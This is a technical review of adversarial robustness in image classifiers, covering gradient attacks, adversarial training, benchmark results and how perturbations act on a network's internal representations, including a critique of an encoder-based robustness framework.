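# Analysing the adversarial robustness of classifiers through their learned representations

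## Adversarial examples and the representations inside a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and output a label such as "car" or "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and changed the pixels by amounts that are hard to see. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their published sample an ostrich.

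Researchers usually measure this weakness by altering the input and checking whether the output label changes. They can also examine how the alteration changes the representation, which is the list of numbers that one of the network's internal layers produces. This second kind of study is the subject here.

Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than an adversarial change of the same size. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero using adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Other networks, trained from scratch on different data, also misclassified many of the adversarial images, so the weakness was not specific to one training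 run.

### Budgets, adversarial risk and robust accuracy

We can make "slightly" precise by writing the altered input as x + δ and measuring the change δ with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ, measured in ℓ2, that would produce a given wrong label. Most later researchers instead fix a perturbation budget ε and ask whether any δ with norm at most ε changes the label.

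Most published results use one of two datasets and one of three budgets. CIFAR-10 has small colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, and the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Digital images commonly store brightness in 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to eight levels. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by the full eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

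The adversarial risk of a classifier f is the chance that an attacker with budget ε can make it wrong on an input x with true label y:

R(f) = E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The term in curly brackets is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the maximum is 1 if at least one allowed δ causes a wrong label. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers instead report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A better attack can only lower this figure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for those inputs.

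### How many small changes add up

A linear score is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does best by moving every input value by the full ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. In symbols δ = ε·sign(w), and the score moves by

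ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w.

A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives each one a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, so that no single number has much effect on the score. An attacker can change each number by up to 8/255 and match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, so this shifts the score by about 0.96. Random signs would typically shift it by about 0.017, some 55 times less. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an ℓ∞ change of 0.25.

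They then extended the argument to deep networks. Training minimises a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the true label. Near a given input the loss is roughly linear, and its gradient ∇L takes the place of w, so an attacker can take one step δ = ε·sign(∇L) to increase the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With the same budget of 0.25, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits.

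Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their arithmetic is exact for a linear score, but their claim about deep networks has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart and found that it crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, more than lines in random directions crossed. The gradient at the starting point is therefore useful for finding a damaging direction, but it doesn't accurately describe how the score changes throughout the region inside the budget. If the score were linear out to ε, a single step would already be the best attack, and the multi-step attacks that researchers now use would not improve on it.

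### Adversarial training

The most successful defence trains the network on adversarial examples. It replaces the usual goal of low average loss with a low worst-case loss, where θ stands for the network's weights:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. The objective uses the loss L instead of the number of errors because an error count has no useful gradient.

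Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate answer to the inner problem. It starts from the clean image or a random point inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then pulls any value that has gone further than ε from the original back to the limit:

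δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

PGD also keeps pixel values within the valid range. After a fixed number of steps, the trainer updates θ on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data, then makes new ones for the next batch. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so the network trains only against the attacks that PGD finds.

Choosing perturbations to maximise the loss matters a great deal in adversarial training, as an early control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues showed. Training on FGSM examples cut their network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error between 86% and 91%.

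More attack steps make the attack stronger but training slower, and the gains in robust accuracy shrink quickly. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of steps in the last phase of training an ImageNet model. Robust accuracy was 50.6% with one step, 52.3% with two and 52.5% with three, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. Three steps are still used for ImageNet. The robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three steps and tested with 100.

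Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured what the procedure buys on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. Accuracy in per cent, with PGD of 20 steps as the attack:

| Attack budget (ℓ∞) | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

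A network trained in the standard way is nearly useless once an attacker can change each pixel value by up to two brightness levels. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by eleven percentage points, but accuracy then declines only slowly as the attacker is allowed larger changes.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD depends on gradients, and a defence can spoil the gradients without making the classifier more robust. For example, rounding an undefended network's class scores to one decimal place makes them flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Yet nearly every input, including adversarial examples, gets the same label as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it, attack the original network and use the resulting images on the rounded one. Researchers call this false appearance of robustness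 gradient masking. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

Standard attack suites catch part of the problem. The usual one is AutoAttack, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a third gradient method that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Square Attack is included because gradient masking cannot stop an attack that needs no gradients. An attacker with access to the weights should do at least as well as one without, so a defence is suspect if it resists the first but not the second. The testing framework in *Auto-ART* (2026) screens for this, using a gap of 0.15 between the two kinds of attack as its threshold.

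A fixed suite of attacks can still miss adversarial examples that a tailored attack finds. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack, and the two sometimes differ. One network, whose layers keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero, has 18.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. In an adaptive evaluation, another network with the same defence had 0.16% accuracy.

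MeanSparse is a defence that adds an operator to an adversarially trained network to flatten small variations in its internal activations. Adding it to the leaderboard's top model raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the whole gain came from making adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find. An adaptive attack that replaces the operator with a smooth function when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the operator.

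Defences that act on the representation have a poor record. A 2019 method that restricts where hidden activations may lie and a 2020 method based on clustering are near the bottom of the same leaderboard, at 0.28% and 0.00% respectively. An undefended network also scores zero. Evidently, a network can arrange its representations of clean images neatly and still have no robustness.

### The current benchmarks

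In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision transformer for a long time, mostly on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best RobustBench entry, ranked by best known result, scores 73.71%, and the model with which Madry and colleagues established PGD training in 2018 scores 44.04%.

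On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy at 4/255 is 71.0%, which Wang and colleagues achieved with a billion-parameter model and a dataset of more than a billion images. The leaderboard is out of date. Its newest models are from 2024, and its best ImageNet entry reaches 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). That entry also uses MeanSparse, so the CIFAR-10 results are a reason to think 62.12% is somewhat too high.

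Defended models are still less accurate than standard ones on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared each defended model with a standard one of the same or a similar architecture and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Looking inside the classifier

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The representation of an input x at a given layer is the vector g(x) of that layer's outputs, called activations. The classifier is then f = h∘g, an encoder g followed by a decoder h. In a ResNet-18, the final representation has 512 entries, and a single linear layer turns it into class scores.

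It makes sense to treat g(x) as a point in space rather than a list of separate detectors. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then those that scored highest along a random combination of units. Within each collection, the images shared visible traits, such as a round stroke in the same part of a digit. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies more in the space as a whole than in its individual coordinates, which is why later analyses mostly use distances and directions.

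The basic tool for such distances is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. A function F has Lipschitz constant K if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

For F(x) = 3x, the constant is 3. For the score w·x, it is the ℓ1 norm of w when the input change is measured in ℓ∞, so the worked example above was a calculation of this kind. The constant is local if the inequality holds only near one point. The constants of successive functions multiply, so a layer with constant 2 followed by one with constant 3 can stretch a change at most sixfold. Szegedy and colleagues therefore examined networks layer by layer, and *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) repeats the common expectation that networks with smaller constants are more robust. However, a large constant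 permits a large change somewhere, in some direction, and the label may not depend on that direction.

Distances inside a network also lack a natural unit. Multiplying every activation in g(x) by ten and dividing the decoder's weights by ten leaves every label unchanged. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against fixed-size perturbations of the hidden layers, the networks learned larger activations, which made the perturbations relatively small. Szegedy and colleagues, whose network had bounded activations, had earlier found such perturbations more useful in the higher layers than at the input.

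Two classifiers can have the same robust accuracy but fail for different reasons. A small change to the image may move one classifier's representation a long way. The other's representation may hardly move but start close to the point where the decoder switches labels. These failures would need different remedies, and examining the representation as well as the label can help distinguish them.

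## Splitting a classifier into an encoder and a decoder

A classifier with L layers is a chain of functions f₁, f₂, …, f_L, each of which works on the output of the one before. Cutting the chain after layer k gives an encoder and a decoder:

g = f_k ∘ … ∘ f₁ and h = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_(k+1)

The classifier f is split into an encoder g and a decoder h, so that f(x) = h(g(x)) for every input x. The representation g(x) must contain everything that the later layers use. In a ResNet, for example, each block adds its input to the output of its layers, so if the split falls inside a block, g(x) must also include that block's input.

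We can split the classifier at any k from 0 to L. At k = 0, the encoder is the identity function, so the representation is the image itself and the decoder is the whole classifier. An adversarial change then moves the representation by exactly δ, and every adversarial example counts as a failure of the decoder. At k = L, the decoder is the identity function and the representation is the classifier's output, so every adversarial example counts as a failure of the encoder. The choice of k doesn't change the predicted labels or the robust accuracy, but it does change which part we hold responsible for a failure. A claim that the encoder is at fault therefore means little unless it specifies the layer.

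Researchers most often cut the network just before the final linear layer. The decoder then computes a score w_k·z + b_k for each class k from the representation z, and the boundary between any two classes is flat. The decoder margin, which is the distance from a representation to the nearest point where the label changes, is therefore easy to calculate. But the encoder then contains all the nonlinear layers, which are hard to analyse.

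Many papers use "decoder" for the second half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds the image. Here, that half is a generator, and a decoder always produces class scores or a label. When someone perturbs a representation, the generator produces an image to look at, while the decoder produces a label, even for a vector that no image produces.

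### One classifier, many representations

Let W be the weight matrix of a linear decoder and A any invertible matrix. Replace the encoder g by Ag, and W by WA⁻¹. The scores are then

(WA⁻¹)(A g(x)) = W g(x)

so every score, every label and the robust accuracy at every budget are the same as before. The distances between representations are different, unless A only rotates or reflects the space. Suppose three images have the representations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), so that the third is closer to the first than the second is. Doubling the second coordinate moves the third to (0, 4), and now the second is closer.

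Rescaling a representation can change the result of a robustness analysis even when the classifier is equally robust. Suppose the decoder uses only the first coordinate and switches labels when it reaches 2. Suppose also that an attacker can move the representation from (0, 0) by at most 0.5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The total movement is at most about 1.12, which is less than the distance of 2 to the boundary, so the label is safe. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, the label is just as safe because the decoder ignores that coordinate, but the largest movement is now about 10. This is more than the distance to the boundary, so comparing the two no longer proves that the label is safe.

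*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) states the general result for any representation that feeds into a linear layer, and recommends separating quantities that depend on A, such as cosine similarity, from those that don't. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) further concludes that Euclidean geometry is not necessarily the right geometry for a representation. The effect can be large in real networks. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), rescaling the final representations of three standard image classifiers without changing the classifiers' function moved those representations by 23% to 30% of the largest possible Procrustes distance. This distance measures how much two sets of points differ after the best rotation of one onto the other.

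Splitting the network at a deeper layer has the same ambiguity. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. As *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. According to *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), the next layer can cancel a change of coordinates exactly in a plain multilayer network, but sometimes only approximately in a transformer, because of the normalisation steps between layers.

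There is still a case for using the coordinates that training produces. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that training is sensitive to linear changes of coordinates, and that Euclidean distances between examples tend to be similar across separately trained networks. That agreement would be surprising if the coordinates were arbitrary. Distances can therefore tell us something about what training does, but to be evidence of robustness, a distance has to be compared with another in the same coordinates, such as the distance to the decoder's boundary. Even that comparison can depend on the coordinates, as the example above showed.

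### Frozen encoders and new heads

Ordinary training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, and the split between them exists only in the analysis. It becomes real when someone trains an encoder, freezes its weights and fits a new decoder, or head, to its representations. People do this to reuse a large pretrained network for a new task, and it also works well for experiments on the decoder alone. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) trained small convolutional encoders with a linear head, froze them, then fitted two other kinds of head to the same representations.

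The choice of coordinates matters for only some heads. According to *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023), the lowest loss that a new linear head can reach is the same on g as on Ag, since the head's weights can undo A. A head that assigns each image to the class with the nearest centroid cannot undo A, so its predictions can change. For example, if the second and third of the three points above were class centroids, doubling one coordinate would change the label of the first. A linear head with a penalty on large weights is also affected, because A changes how large the weights need to be.

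Fitting a head to a frozen encoder can change where the decision boundaries lie, but not how far an attack moves the representation. How much this can raise or lower robustness is an empirical question, though an early theory of adversarial examples implied that it would have essentially no effect.

### Comparing the classifier with a human observer

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, started by observing that the usual definition leaves out the person who would still label the altered image correctly. They added an oracle, f\*, which is the process that produces the true labels. For photographs the oracle is a person, and for malicious PDF files it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and records what the file does.

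They next assume that the oracle also has an encoder and a decoder, f\* = h\*∘g\*. For human vision, they cite evidence from neuroscience that the brain transforms an image through a series of visual areas, after which a simple decision rule is enough to classify it. A change then counts as "small" if it is small in the oracle's representation. An adversarial example is an input x′ that is less than some distance δ\* from x in that representation and has the same true label as x, but gets a different label from the classifier.

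The third premise is that the classifier gives the same label to any two inputs x and x′ whose representations g(x) and g(x′) are less than δ apart, except in cases that have probability zero. The paper calls this property continuity almost everywhere and claims that almost all popular classifiers have it.

From these premises they derive a condition for what they call strong robustness, meaning that the classifier almost never gives different labels to two inputs that are close for the oracle and have the same true label. Writing d\* and d for distance in the two representations, the condition is

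d\*(g\*(x), g\*(x′)) < δ\* ⇒ d(g(x), g(x′)) < δ

In words, inputs that are close for the oracle must also be close for the classifier. This condition is sufficient for strong robustness because a change that is small for the oracle is then small for the classifier, and by the third premise the label stays the same. Wang, Gao and Qi also claim that the condition is necessary. Since it does not involve the decoder, they conclude that the encoder determines whether a classifier is strongly robust.

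A single unnecessary feature is enough to break the condition. Suppose the oracle uses one feature of the input and the classifier uses that feature plus another. An attacker can change the second feature freely without affecting the oracle's representation of the input. The classifier may still be perfectly accurate on ordinary data, because the two features normally vary together. The paper cites two detectors of malicious PDF files that used superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section. An automated search found altered files that evaded the detectors every time. The paper also suggests that different networks learn similar unnecessary features, which would explain why adversarial images made for one network often fool another.

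A classifier can miss features that the oracle uses, have extra ones, or both, so there are four cases:

| Features the oracle needs | Extra features | Strongly robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | No | No |
| All present | Yes | No | Yes |
| All present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some missing | No | Yes | No |

In this scheme, accuracy depends only on what information the representation is missing, and robustness depends only on what extra information it contains. An ordinary image classifier would belong in the second row because it is accurate but not robust.

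### Problems with the argument

The decoder seems not to matter because of how the third premise is worded. Wang, Gao and Qi first define continuity with a δ that may be different for each input. Almost any classifier meets that definition, since every point off the boundary is some distance from it. But their proofs use one fixed δ for all inputs, which amounts to a strong assumption about the decoder margin, that practically every representation is at least δ from the nearest boundary. If the representations fill a connected region, only a constant classifier can meet the fixed-δ version, because a chain of steps shorter than δ joins any two points.

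The proof that the condition is necessary has a separate gap. It assumes that two inputs far apart in the classifier's representation must get different labels, but two pictures of cars can be far apart and both be labelled "car". In the earlier example, where the decoder used only the first coordinate, the second coordinate could move any distance without changing the label. The condition is therefore sufficient, given the third premise, but not necessary.

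The same example weakens the result about unnecessary features. An extra feature is harmful only if the decoder uses it and the attacker can change it enough. Suppose the score is z₁ + 0.1z₂, the oracle uses only z₁, and an image at (1, 0) changes label when its score falls below zero. With z₁ fixed, the attacker must lower z₂ by more than 10. This makes no difference to the oracle, but a pixel budget may rule it out. If the budget lets the attacker lower z₂ by at most 3 without changing z₁, the score stays at 0.7 or above. The framework doesn't account for the feature's weight or how far the attacker can move it, though both matter.

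Sizes also disappear from a result that the authors summarise as "norm doesn't matter". If the classifier and oracle have the same feature space and measure distance with two different norms, they argue, the classifier is strongly robust. It is true that any two norms on an n-dimensional space agree about which sequences of points converge. They can still disagree greatly about how long a given change is:

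‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n ‖v‖∞

For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so the usual ℓ∞ budget allows changes with a much larger ℓ2 norm than the usual ℓ2 budget does. A classifier that is robust at one of these budgets may fail at the other.

Wang, Gao and Qi also use the wrong term for their condition, though this is easy to fix. They say the classifier's topology must be "finer" than the oracle's, but the correct word is "coarser". A topology is a collection of open sets, and the finer of two topologies contains all the open sets of the other, which is the standard definition they give in their appendix. If the classifier's topology is finer, inputs that are close enough for the classifier must be close for the oracle, which is the reverse of their condition. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has the coarsest topology possible, and it meets their condition.

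That encoder also shows how little strong robustness requires. The paper notes that a classifier that gives every image the same label is strongly robust, and that a useful classifier must also be accurate. Robust accuracy accounts for this because it counts correct labels, so a constant classifier scores 10% on ten equally common classes.

Finally, the authors infer that a classifier meeting their third premise is either robust at almost every input or at almost none, but their own measurements fall between these extremes. They attacked a standard network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, and its accuracy fell from 93.95% on clean images to 78.07% when the attack could change each value by one brightness level, 37.67% at five levels and 20.92% at ten. They proposed a graded measure of robustness to deal with such cases. The framework is still useful for its qualitative point that a classifier is at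 risk when its representation responds strongly to something that people ignore.

### Changing the decoder and keeping the encoder

If the decoder hardly mattered, different heads on the same frozen encoder would be about equally robust. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang (2026) tested something close to this by replacing linear heads with ones that choose the class whose centroid is nearest to the representation in ℓ2 distance.

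He reasoned that linear scores are more sensitive to changes in the representation than distances to centroids are. In a high-dimensional space, a representation z is nearly perpendicular to most of the decoder's weight vectors w. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average angle between them was 66.81° for the correct class and 90.01° for the others. When the two are nearly perpendicular, the score w·z is close to zero, so even a small movement of z changes it by a large proportion. The distance to a centroid is usually far from zero, so the same movement changes it by a smaller proportion.

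This argument has a problem, because a head with one fixed centroid c_k per class is itself a linear head. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) shows this by expanding the squared distance:

−‖z − c_k‖² = −z·z + 2c_k·z − c_k·c_k

The term −z·z is the same for every class, so removing it changes no label and leaves a linear score with weights 2c_k and bias −c_k·c_k. But removing it changes each score's proportional sensitivity, so the same classifier can have two quite different sensitivities, depending on how we write its scores. A label depends on the differences between scores, but Kai Wang acknowledges that his analysis covers only individual scores and leaves the effect on the final label open.

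The plain ℓ2 head had mixed results. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points under APGD-CE, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. On the leading ImageNet model, it lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang attributes the drop to the large number of classes, which a distance rule separates less well.

His main experiment used a more complicated head. It keeps a running average centroid for each class and computes a second set of centroids from the current batch of images, using the original linear head's predictions to decide which image belongs to which class. A small trained layer mixes the two sets, and the label comes from the nearest mixed centroid. This hybrid is not a fixed linear decoder, since the score of one image depends partly on the other images in the batch. Wang attached it to frozen encoders from models on the RobustBench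 leaderboard and trained only the head, on adversarial examples, for one or two passes through the data. These are the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Leaderboard rank of the model | Clean, original head | Clean, hybrid head | Robust, original head | Robust, hybrid head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 93.4 | 92.0 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| 9 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
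| 43 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 58.0 | 63.6 |

The gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, and 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

Wang ran an adaptive attack. The hybrid head's class assignments change abruptly, which can make gradient attacks unreliable, so he attacked two substitutes and tested the resulting images on the real model. The substitutes were the original linear head and a version of the hybrid with the abrupt changes smoothed out. He also ran Square Attack directly on the hybrid, and reported the lowest accuracy from any of these attacks.

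This is a serious attempt at a fair test, but the gains are too small for me to rely on yet. To save computation, Wang used 40 attack steps instead of 100 and only 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the total. With that many images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 40% is about one point, which is larger than some of the CIFAR-100 gains. The hybrid heads also had more adversarial training than the original heads. MeanSparse had a similar gain on the same leaderboard and lost all of it under a better attack.

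It is also unclear whether the ℓ2 distance is responsible. On the leading ImageNet model, the full hybrid raised robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6%. Robust accuracy was only 58.4% without the running centroids and 58.8% without the mixing layer, so most of the gain required both. Replacing distances with inner products in the hybrid lowered robust accuracy to 55.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 73.1%.

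Khan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that tests this question more cleanly. They compared three heads on the same frozen encoder: the linear head from the original training; a support vector machine, which is a linear head fitted to leave a wide gap between classes; and a prototype head, which chooses the class of the nearest learned example. They measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. On MNIST, the average change needed was 0.91 for both the linear head and the support vector machine, and 1.57 for the prototype head. The three heads had clean accuracies within about half a point of each other. Khan and colleagues concluded that the head was the dominant factor in their study.

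The paper's prototype head has one prototype per class and uses Euclidean distance, so it too is equivalent to a linear head. All three heads are therefore sets of linear weights on identical representations, and they differ only in where they place the boundaries. That difference accounts for a factor of 1.7, although part of the factor may come from the attacks. The FGSM and PGD tests used a different loss for the prototype head than for the other two, and the paper did not include AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner results were also unstable. Between two runs on a small subset of ImageNet, the average for the linear head rose from 0.36 to 0.46.

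Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with encoders trained to amplify small input changes less. On MNIST, the average change needed rose to 1.79 for the two linear heads and 2.93 for the prototype head. Improving the encoder multiplied the figure by 1.9 to 2.0 and changing the head multiplied it by 1.6 to 1.7, so improving the encoder helped slightly more on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed with the prototype head was 0.194 with either encoder, less than half the usual ℓ2 budget. Changing the head alone did not protect a standard encoder against a strong attack. On MNIST, PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 reduced the standard encoder's accuracy to nearly zero with all three heads, while the improved encoder with the prototype head kept about 53%.

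## Ways to define a perturbation on the representation

An ordinary attacker changes the pixels of an image, which changes its representation. Some researchers study this change in the representation. Others alter the representation directly, or alter an inner layer of a generator that produces the image. These attackers have different powers, so a result about one applies to another only if some argument connects the two.

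### The induced set

Let B(x, ε) be the ball of all inputs within ε of x. The induced set contains every representation that an ordinary attacker can reach from x:

g(B(x, ε)) = { g(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

An adversarial input exists in B(x, ε) exactly when the decoder gives a wrong label to some point in the set of representations induced by B(x, ε). This definition is more closely connected to ordinary input attacks than any other in this section.

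The induced set depends only on the encoder, so all the heads on a shared pretrained encoder face the same one. In the threat model of *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), the attacker perturbs the encoder's input in order to change the prediction of a separate downstream classifier. (Some information-theoretic analyses perturb the whole distribution of inputs instead of one input at a time.)

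For a large network, however, the induced set has a complicated shape that nobody can compute exactly. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, studied the set obtained when the cut comes after the last layer, which contains vectors of class scores. They called it the adversarial polytope. It is not convex for networks with several layers, and they judged exact methods too slow even for medium-sized networks.

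Wong and Kolter enclose the induced set, meaning the activations that allowed inputs can produce, in a larger convex set. If no point in the larger set changes the label, then no point in the induced set does either. The reverse doesn't hold, because a point that changes the label may lie in the larger set but outside the induced one. They warn that loose bounds give the attacker too much freedom to choose activations that no actual input produces.

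### The latent ball

The latent ball of radius r contains all points within r of g(x):

B(g(x), r) = { z : ‖z − g(x)‖ ≤ r }

A ball of radius r around the correct representation describes an attacker who can set the layer's values to anything within distance r of the correct ones. People who attack ordinary image classifiers can't do this. Researchers still use the ball because it is simple, in that the label is constant on it whenever r is smaller than the decoder margin. Some training methods also draw perturbed representations from the ball.

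A Lipschitz constant connects the ball to the induced set. Suppose the encoder has Lipschitz constant L on B(x, ε), with input changes measured in the norm of the budget and movements of the representation in the norm of the latent ball. Then for every allowed δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ Lε

so g(x + δ) lies within Lε of g(x). Since this is true of every point in the induced set,

g(B(x, ε)) ⊆ B(g(x), Lε)

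The latent ball of radius Lε is another outer set, so if the decoder gives the same label throughout it, no input attack within ε can change the label. However, the ball is often a crude outer set. Wong and Kolter found that bounds computed by multiplying limits layer by layer were typically worse than their convex sets by many orders of magnitude.

The converse fails because the latent ball usually contains points that are not in the induced set. An encoder may stretch some directions much more than others, while the ball has the same radius in all of them. The ball may also contain points that no input can produce. If the encoder ends in a ReLU, for example, its representations have no negative entries, but a latent ball around a representation with a zero entry always includes points where that entry is negative.

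Nearly all of the latent ball can also be unreachable when the layer has more dimensions than the input. Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, takes in 154,587 numbers, and its second convolutional layer outputs 186,624. A Lipschitz function cannot fill any volume in a space with more dimensions than its input, so the induced set at that layer has zero volume, and a random point from the latent ball is almost certain to be unreachable. A successful attack on the latent ball therefore doesn't imply that an input attack exists.

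### A linear example

Take an encoder that multiplies the first of two input values by 10 and the second by 0.1:

g(x) = Gx, with G = diag(10, 0.1)

An input ball of radius 1 around the origin becomes an ellipse with half-axes 10 and 0.1. The Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is 10, so the covering ball has radius 10. The ellipse has area π and the ball has area 100π, so the attacker cannot reach 99% of the ball.

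Suppose one decoder switches labels when z₁ reaches 1, and another when z₂ reaches 1. Both have a decoder margin of 1 at the origin, and the ball of radius 10 crosses both boundaries. But an attacker who perturbs the input can flip the first decoder's label with a change of 0.1, while flipping the second's requires a change of 10. The inclusion argument guarantees safety for budgets below 0.1 in both cases. This bound is exact for the first decoder but a hundred times too small for the second.

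The attacker's best direction also differs between the two spaces. Let n = w_k − w_j be the difference between the decoder's weight vectors for a wrong class k and the correct class j. An input change δ raises the score of k relative to j by n·Gδ = (Gᵀn)·δ, so the best δ of a given ℓ2 length points along Gᵀn. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) states this result for any linear encoder and decoder.

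If n = (1, 1), an attack on the latent ball pushes equally along both coordinates and gains 10√2, or about 14.1. The best input attack points along (10, 0.1), gains about 10.0 and hardly uses the second coordinate. Stevinson and colleagues checked the formula on small networks that compress the evidence for 6 to 90 classes into a third as many dimensions. PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0 for random perturbations.

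For this encoder, measuring distance as ‖G⁻¹(z − g(x))‖ removes the slack, because it turns the ellipse into a ball of radius 1, which matches the induced set exactly. This uses the freedom to change coordinates described in the previous section. A deep encoder generally has no single matrix G that works for all inputs, or even throughout one input ball.

### Copying another image's representation

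In feature matching, the attacker changes a source image x_s so that its representation copies that of a chosen guide image x_g. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the method, which solves

min over x′ of ‖g(x′) − g(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker has the same power as in the first definition and looks for the point in the induced set nearest to g(x_g). The search does not use the decoder or the class labels.

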